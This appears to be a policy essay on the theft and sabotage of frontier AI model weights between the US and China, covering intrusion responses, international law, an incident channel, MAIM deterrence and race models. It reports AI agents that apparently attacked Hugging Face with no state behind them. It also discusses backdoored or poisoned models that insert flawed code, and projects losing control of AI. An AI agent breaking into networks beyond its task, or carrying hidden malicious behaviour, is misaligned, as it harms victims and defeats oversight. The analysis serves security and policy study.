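| Expel him | An end to this access | Ordinary defence, or a last chance to act if he sees it coming |
| Pause training | Protection for the unfinished model | A sign that the company suspects sabotage |
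| Accuse his government | A warning to others and some pressure on the government | A bluff, or the groundwork for penalties |
| Retaliate | A cost to the attacker | An unprovoked attack, if he was only spying |

Watching an intruder is the best way to learn what they want, but it gives them time to copy the weights. It makes the most sense if the company can limit what leaves its network or move its most valuable files without alerting the intruder.

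Expulsion is the least provocative of the active choices, because every government expects its spies to lose access sometimes. It may still lead to a struggle. In 2014, American defenders spent about a day driving Russian hackers out of the State Department's email system while the hackers kept trying to get back in. Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the National Security Agency, later compared the struggle to hand-to-hand combat, but it did not spread beyond the network.

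A company can pause training without accusing anyone, but pausing is expensive. If the cluster has 100,000 chips that would each rent for $2 an hour, a week's pause wastes about $34 million. If sabotage would do $200 million of damage and the pause would prevent all of it, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of sabotage exceeds 17 per cent. The company should therefore keep training if the chance is 10 per cent and pause if it is 31 per cent. A pause may alarm an intruder who was only spying, because it suggests that the company fears sabotage and may respond accordingly.

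Retaliation needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could turn spying into a real conflict. A government that wanted to be 90 per cent sure of sabotage before acting would need four independent signs of this strength. The probability would be 64 per cent with two signs, 88 per cent with three and 97 per cent with four. Signs from a single intrusion are seldom independent, because the same stolen password may explain several of them, and a government that counts them separately will be too confident.

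The company can watch the intruder, expel him or pause without asking anyone. If it expels him at once, it may destroy the evidence that officials need to judge his purpose. If it watches him for a month, it takes a risk on behalf of the whole country. Plans agreed in advance would help, and experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

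Officials can retract an accusation more easily if they make it privately. A public accusation warns other companies but makes it harder for either government to back down, and the accused government will probably deny it. If investigators have established who broke in but not why, officials should not allege a motive.

### What could make AI assets different

Punishing a thief may deter the next theft, but it can't bring back the weights he has already copied. The pressure to act is therefore strongest before the copying ends, when officials know least about the intruder. If the copying has finished, a government determined to limit the damage might try to disable the computers on which the thief runs the model. The thief's government might consider this sabotage the first real attack, because the theft only copied data.

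A stolen model loses its value quickly, which gives a government reason both to act fast and to hold back. If open models will match the stolen one in four months, a government that spends three months investigating can protect only the last month of its company's advantage. Officials who believe that the advantage matters enormously will want to act on weaker evidence. But a more patient government can reason that most of the loss will disappear by itself in four months, which is a good argument against risking a war over it. Patience is harder if officials expect the thief to use those months to get permanently ahead.

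Private ownership of AI assets makes signals harder to interpret. A foreign government may not know whether a company paused its training because of an intrusion, a software fault or a change of plan. It may also assume that Washington ordered something the company did on its own. American law forbids companies to break into an attacker's computers in retaliation, but a foreign service that found its servers disabled might doubt that a company had broken that law without official approval.

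Data centres may also serve military users. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts don't show whether military work runs on the same machines as commercial training, and an intruder may not know. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) describes a similar danger from mixing nuclear and non-nuclear systems, which he calls entanglement (Nye uses the word for mutual dependence). An attack on a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces could look like preparation for nuclear war, even if the attacker meant to affect only a conventional one. In the AI equivalent, the victim would mistake commercial spying for an attempt to reach the armed forces' planning software. Running military work on separate machines would reduce this danger, at some cost.

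An altered model creates a different pressure because the victim may discover the change late. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between degrading a model's abilities, which ordinary performance tests can reveal fairly easily, and hiding malicious behaviour in it. In their scenario, Chinese intelligence corrupts an American coding model so that it inserts subtle flaws into American software. The developer finds out nine months after release, when banks, defence contractors and government agencies can no longer tell which of their code is safe.

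The scenario is fictional, but it shows why late discovery could be dangerous. The victim would have to decide how to respond without knowing how much of its infrastructure the attacker could disable. If officials feared that the attacker could disable much of it, they might want to act first.

### Copying, altering and destroying under international law

No treaty deals specifically with stolen or corrupted models, so governments have to apply general rules. International law doesn't clearly prohibit spying as such, though a spy's methods may break other rules. Governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign network violates the host country's sovereignty.

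*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts states' positions on when a cyber operation violates sovereignty into three groups. France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, treat any unauthorised access by another state as a violation. Most Western governments also require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with inherently governmental work, as does the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. Both spy extensively abroad, which a strict rule would make unlawful.

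The threshold for a use of force is higher. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would qualify. States have a right of self-defence only after an armed attack, which most governments consider a graver category. The United States, however, holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, so it claims a right to respond militarily at a lower threshold than most of its allies do.

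| Operation | If any unauthorised access is a violation | If a violation requires harmful effects | Use of force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Violation | Usually no violation | Almost certainly not |
| Secretly altering a model | Violation | Disputed, at least until harm appears | Only if it leads to serious physical harm |
| Destroying a data centre's equipment | Violation | Violation | Probably, if the damage is serious |

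Alteration is the hardest case. Someone who holds that effects are necessary could argue that a model with a hidden backdoor is already faulty, but Kurosaki points out that the victim can't demonstrate the fault until the model misbehaves, perhaps years later. He also cites research which found that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the data used to train major models for as little as $60, so the cost of an operation is a poor guide to its legal or political seriousness.

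The victim's legal options depend on whether the theft was an unlawful act by a state. If it was, the victim may take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling a server abroad. If it was not, the victim can use only unfriendly but legal measures, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats, unless it can plead necessity. That plea requires a grave and imminent danger, which is hard to prove from a hidden flaw in a model.

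Kurosaki thinks this makes the United States inconsistent, because it treats American weights as a national security asset while declining to say that a foreign spy who copies them breaks international law. He sees customary law moving towards the stricter rule, partly because states that break it tend to deny their conduct instead of claiming a right to it. This is a fair reading of what many governments say. But the states with the most capable intelligence services keep intruding on one another's networks, and a rule they routinely break in secret will not restrain them much.

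He also overstates the loss when he writes that a state whose weights are stolen loses the capability itself, since it loses only exclusive use of the model. This matters for escalation because a government that described a theft as the destruction of the model would find it easier to justify a disproportionate response.

A stricter rule could make escalation less likely or more likely. It would give victims a legal, limited way to retaliate, which might satisfy a government that would otherwise act recklessly. But it would also make thousands of ordinary intrusions grounds for retaliation. Because states spy so often, the law's current vagueness probably prevents more conflicts than it causes, though this could change if one theft did exceptional harm.

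### An attack that no state ordered

Investigators who consider only spies and saboteurs may overlook the true culprit. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably been responsible for the attack, which had no state behind it.

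The public therefore didn't get an explanation that turned out to be essential until four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack ended. OpenAI could provide it because it held the agents' records. An outside investigator would have found it harder to work out, and a foreign government might not have believed the explanation.

Adding a third explanation changes the earlier calculation. Suppose the security team starts with a 10 per cent chance of sabotage, 70 per cent for spying and 20 per cent for an AI agent that no government sent. If such agents obtain permission to change files in 60 per cent of cases, then out of 100 intrusions the sign would appear in 8 cases of sabotage, 14 of spying and 12 involving an agent. The probability of sabotage is then 24 per cent instead of 31, and there is a 35 per cent chance that no state ordered the intrusion. These figures are also invented,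 but leaving out a real possibility always makes the remaining ones look too likely.

Officials have made a similar mistake before. In February 1998, intruders got into American military networks while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, partly because of the timing, but investigators found that the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

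CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. The Hugging Face breach makes this concern more concrete, although it involved two companies rather than rival governments, so it can't show how Washington or Beijing would have reacted. If an American company's agents had instead broken into a Chinese military laboratory during a crisis, four days could have been too long to wait for an explanation.

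### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel that might shorten such a wait. Their last official dialogue on AI took place in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI again.

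In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. Leaving out the most contentious subject probably made agreement easier. Within a week, the two countries' leaders agreed to a channel during Xi's visit to Washington.

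The United States and China described their AI dialogue and incident channel in almost the same way. The White House, using Trump's preferred name for AI, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The official passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't define an incident or specify who would answer a message or how quickly.

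Bessent was more specific on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, he also said in the speech that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He said the two governments were still setting up the channel.

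Such a channel suits a case like the Hugging Face breach. If an American company discovered that its agents had attacked a Chinese network, Washington could tell Beijing before Chinese investigators reached their own conclusion. The channel is much less useful for theft and sabotage, because a government that had ordered an operation would not report it. The victim could still use it to ask for an explanation or warn the other side to stop. A guilty government could falsely blame a runaway AI system, so the victim would want records as proof. Those records might reveal how the model works.

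Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

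In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower but firmer agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments confirmed it. A similar written promise that humans will decide whether to retaliate for cyberattacks would be useful, because a person might at least ask whether the attacker was really a state.

By early December, neither government appeared to have publicly reported using the new channel. They could have exchanged a warning privately, but there is no public evidence yet that the channel works, or even that it is fully in operation.

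Older channels have a mixed record. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk reduction link for cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In 2022, China suspended regular talks under a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024.

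Godek and Elmgren nevertheless use the maritime agreement as a model in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that such arrangements can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways. The 2022 suspension suggests that they also depend on neither side treating the talks as a favour it can withdraw when relations worsen. For AI incidents, the two governments could start by naming officials who will answer at any hour and sending a test message every month, so that they at least learn before a crisis if messages are going unanswered.

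## Whether theft steadies or unsettles rivalry between great powers

A theft of frontier weights would affect whether the country behind in AI feels safe enough to stay behind, and whether the country ahead tries to make its lead permanent. A hotline can help two governments through a single incident, but it has little effect on either of these.

### How theft could work either way

Theft could steady a rivalry by giving the weaker side less reason to start a war. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless may choose to fight now rather than submit later. If its spies can copy the rival's best model, it won't fall as far behind. Theft also makes it harder for the leader to dominate other countries. Wildeford and Delaney cite possible theft as one reason to doubt that the first country with superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would dominate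 the world. Hendrycks and Khoja, who are among their opponents, accept part of this argument. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

The opposite argument is that theft makes the rivalry less stable. A developer whose lead has shrunk from eight months to two has less time for safety testing before a rival overtakes it. The thief has avoided the expense of catching up and can use its own chips to train the next model. It can also remove the stolen model's safeguards, and the altered copy may then leak or be sold. The leader's government responds by hiding its developers' work, and the rival assumes the worst because it can no longer see what they are doing.

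| Effect of theft | Step | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Steadies | The gap narrows | The thief has enough chips to use the model and can steal again when the leader improves it |
| Steadies | The weaker side has less reason to strike first | It fears domination and expects to be able to go on stealing |
| Steadies | The leader loses hope of dominance | It knows or assumes that it can't keep its models to itself |
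| Unsettles | Both sides speed up | The leader learns of the theft and can go faster by taking more risks |
| Unsettles | Models without safeguards spread | The thief removes the safeguards and fails to keep the copy secure |
| Unsettles | The leader becomes more secretive | Its rival can no longer judge its progress and fears the worst |

If the theft stays secret, the state that stole may feel safer, but the leading state still believes it is ahead and may try to exploit its lead. Discovering the theft gives the leading state less hope of dominance, but also a reason to work faster and more secretly.

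Soviet spying on the atomic bomb both steadied and unsettled the rivalry with the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Soviet intelligence details of the bomb's design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and made a preventive war against the Soviet Union more dangerous. It also alarmed American officials, and five months later Harry Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The comparison with AI is loose, because a stolen model may be outdated within a year, while a bomb design stays useful for decades.

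Theft also reassures the weaker side only about being dominated by the leader. A copy of the model doesn't help if the weaker side fears that the leader will lose control of its AI. Once the thief starts building on the copy, two projects could lose control of their AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of how AI rivals might restrain each other relies mainly on sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data-labelling company Scale AI at the time.

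*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence would either control it and be able to crush its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. A state that expects this has little reason to try. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It relies on the threat of sabotage before the project is finished, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

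Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the world, because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. They say building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They propose that states agree on a ladder of responses, so that a rival doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

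| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading a training run |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the plants that power them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

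They don't want the United States to try to stop every theft by a rival superpower. In their view, security that strong would take years to build and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most American AI companies. They would settle for stopping terrorists and insiders who want to release models for ideological reasons. They worry less about a rival having a copy than about a public release of weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

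### Security against theft hides progress

A state can't disable a dangerous project it doesn't know about, and it may attack a harmless one it has misunderstood. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends on each side seeing what the other is building, at first mainly through spies. But the isolated networks and small need-to-know teams that make weights harder to steal also make it harder for spies to find out how good the next model will be.

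Shutting out spies could provoke an attack by making a rival less certain how far behind it is. In an invented example, a rival will attack only if it sees at least a one-in-five chance that the leader is more than a year ahead. Its spies are good enough for it to put the lead at four to eight months, so it does nothing. The leader then shuts the spies out of its laboratories, and the rival can say only that the lead is between zero and 16 months. If it considers every figure in that range equally likely, it sees a one-in-four chance that the lead exceeds a year, so it attacks even though the actual lead hasn't changed.

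Stealing a rival's model weights can be the most informative kind of spying, because the thief can test the model instead of guessing its abilities from chip purchases and intercepted messages. The thief may find the model less frightening than expected. But the weights don't show what the rival is training now.

In principle, a state could reveal its progress without giving away its models. A rival mainly needs to know how many chips a project uses and whether AI systems are running the research on their own. This information is small enough to send out under a data limit that would block the theft of weights. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. An AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the project had followed the rules, so that inspectors would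 not learn trade secrets.

An AI inspector, if it worked, would let a state tighten security without alarming its rival. But it could also leak valuable methods, so both governments would have to trust it and agree on who builds it. Until they do, better security makes theft less likely but makes the other side more nervous.

### The objections to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even determined spies would misjudge a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, which is why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough may also come too fast for spies to report, or happen in a laboratory they aren't watching. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing project, Washington might misread the purpose and sabotage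 it. Since each side knows the other might attack on bad information, each has a reason to attack first. Arnold adds that the spying MAIM requires is hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to win the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both essays.) They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't make rivals easier to observe. But if governments have prepared to attack on warning, a false warning does more harm.

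David Abecassis's main objection in *Refining MAIM* is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay, but it gives only his own views. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because the recursion might run too quickly for a rival to respond. He also expects developers to approach it gradually, so no single step will seem worth a war. He finds the plan for inspections circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't credibly threaten to punish a step that it needs inspections to detect.

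Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. They point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a blackout, while the automation of research happens gradually inside private companies.

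Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. Theft would leave a gap in that system, because a country that stole finished weights would skip the large training run inspectors were looking for, though it would still need many chips to run thousands of automated researchers.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that threatening sabotage is coercive and could lead to premature attacks. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. In a real dispute, both governments would probably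 claim to be defending themselves, especially if the target was a company training a commercial model.

The point about deterrence is harder to answer. A government that gives up its project saves the money not yet spent, so it loses slightly less than one whose project is stopped by sabotage. But if finishing costs another $100 billion and success is worth $1 trillion, a government that cares only about the average result should continue unless sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project. Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China regularly slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them.

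A state could strengthen its threat by including targets unrelated to AI, but this would also raise the risk of war. The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race, because that government would have to spend money on protection instead of research. This is plausible, but slowing a rival achieves much less than deterring it.

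Theft creates a further problem for MAIM. If American sabotage set a Chinese project back six months, Chinese spies could make up the loss by copying an American model. Sabotage would then hold China back only if the United States could protect its own weights from a superpower, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider such protection implausible. Wildeford and Delaney don't take the argument this far, but it follows from their view that theft could keep China competitive.

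A reader's comment under the article suggests the reply that stealing weights is arguably itself a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. This would explain why theft appears on the covert-sabotage rung of the ladder even though the victim's model still works. Theft does serve the purpose of sabotage if the aim is to prevent dominance. But it doesn't stop a project that might escape human control, because the sabotaged country is soon back at work with a better model.

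The recursion Hendrycks and Khoja describe would also limit how far theft could equalise rivals. If AI systems did ten years' research in one, a thief who needed three months to get a stolen model working would be two and a half years behind at today's pace of research. The thief could try to start a similar recursion, but a leader with more chips would probably pull away again.

### What formal models of races show

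MAIM assumes that rivals are safer when they can see each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) casts doubt on this with a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

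A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% |
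| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% |

In every column, the safest condition is for teams to know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts corners to stay ahead. Whether it is safer for teams to know about each other or only about themselves depends on how much they dislike each other and how much skill matters.

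Armstrong and colleagues don't model theft, but one of their formulas suggests what it would do. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a theft that both sides know about halves the lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 70 per cent. If the theft is secret, the leader keeps its safety level at 0.6, and the thief can win the race with a level just below 0.3, which again makes the chance of disaster about 70 per cent.

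Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, state i beats state j with probability

exp(m × kᵢ) ÷ (exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ))

where k is capability minus safety and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With an advantage of 0.5, a state wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if m is 10.

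In one model of an AI race, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead brings total victory. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back on safety. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a lot. The exception for highly decisive races is awkward for MAIM, because those are the races its supporters worry about most. But the model leaves out inspections and sabotage, which are the reasons MAIM's supporters want openness.

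Other work suggests that the effect of closing a gap depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and theft is one way to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that paper as finding that a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies but lowers it between milder rivals. If so, theft that narrows the gap would make a bitter rivalry safer and a mild one more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked falling behind to less safe development, which is a point in favour of narrowing the gap.

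The trade-off between speed and safety applies equally to a race with theft, but the assumption that capability is fixed doesn't hold there. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both assume that neither side can take the other's capability, whereas a state that steals an AI model learns how capable the leader is and becomes more capable itself. In both papers' models, disasters are accidents caused by poor safety, and neither side can launch a preventive attack. The models therefore can't test the main claim of the argument that theft steadies rivalry, which is that a weaker state is less likely to strike first if theft has narrowed the gap.

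Visibility helps more clearly when both sides want to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give up. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Theft would weaken such a pact, because a laggard that can steal the discoveries has less reason to give anything up for them.

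### Promising not to use the advantage

A leader could instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use AI to threaten other states' survival, even if it became able to. They present restraint as an option worth comparing with others, not necessarily the best one.

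An aggressive government would also promise not to dominate its rivals, then break the promise once it was strong enough. In one of Patell and Guest's game-theoretic models, the promise is credible only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. For example, if domination is worth $10 trillion and breaking the promise costs $1 trillion in trade and reputation, rivals shouldn't believe it. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't solve this, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word. A sincere president may also have a less sincere successor.

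Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make the promise impossible to break or leave whoever breaks it worse off. The last three measures in the table are speculative, and Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would accept them today.

| Measure | What a rival would have to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty | How the models behave, and that nobody has altered them since | Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training |
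| Giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action | The law and how presidents follow it | A president may claim an exception |
| Keeping AI chips in another country, which could seize them if the promise were broken | The number of chips and who controls the building | The chips may be worth less than domination, or the United States might take them back |
| Building weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The weapons, and that no unrestricted ones exist | Either side may find a way to deceive them |
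| Disabling important American assets automatically after an American first strike | The trigger and what it disables | A false alarm could set it off |

Checking the AI systems themselves would be especially hard. A rival would need to know that the models it had seen couldn't or wouldn't help attack it, and that the United States had no secret ones. Ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the necessary technology is immature and that American developers would want to keep their methods secret. Restraint therefore faces the same conflict between security and openness as MAIM does.

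Some of these measures would also make theft easier or lose their effect if a model were stolen. The United States would keep using the chips it held abroad, so its models' weights would be stored in a building controlled by another government. A thief who removed a model's rules about sovereignty would also have a powerful model that was not bound by American promises.

Patell and Guest's best argument is that the promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any country decisive power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. Together, these give the rival a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If American restraint halves the last figure, the total falls to 5 per cent. A rival that would start a preventive war at 8 per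 cent then has no reason to, even though it still distrusts the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja say states can't trust that rivals won't use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. Building trust seems more promising while governments are still unsure what AI will make possible, because modest reassurance can then be enough. It would do less to reduce theft, because a rival that no longer feared an American attack would still gain from a stolen model.
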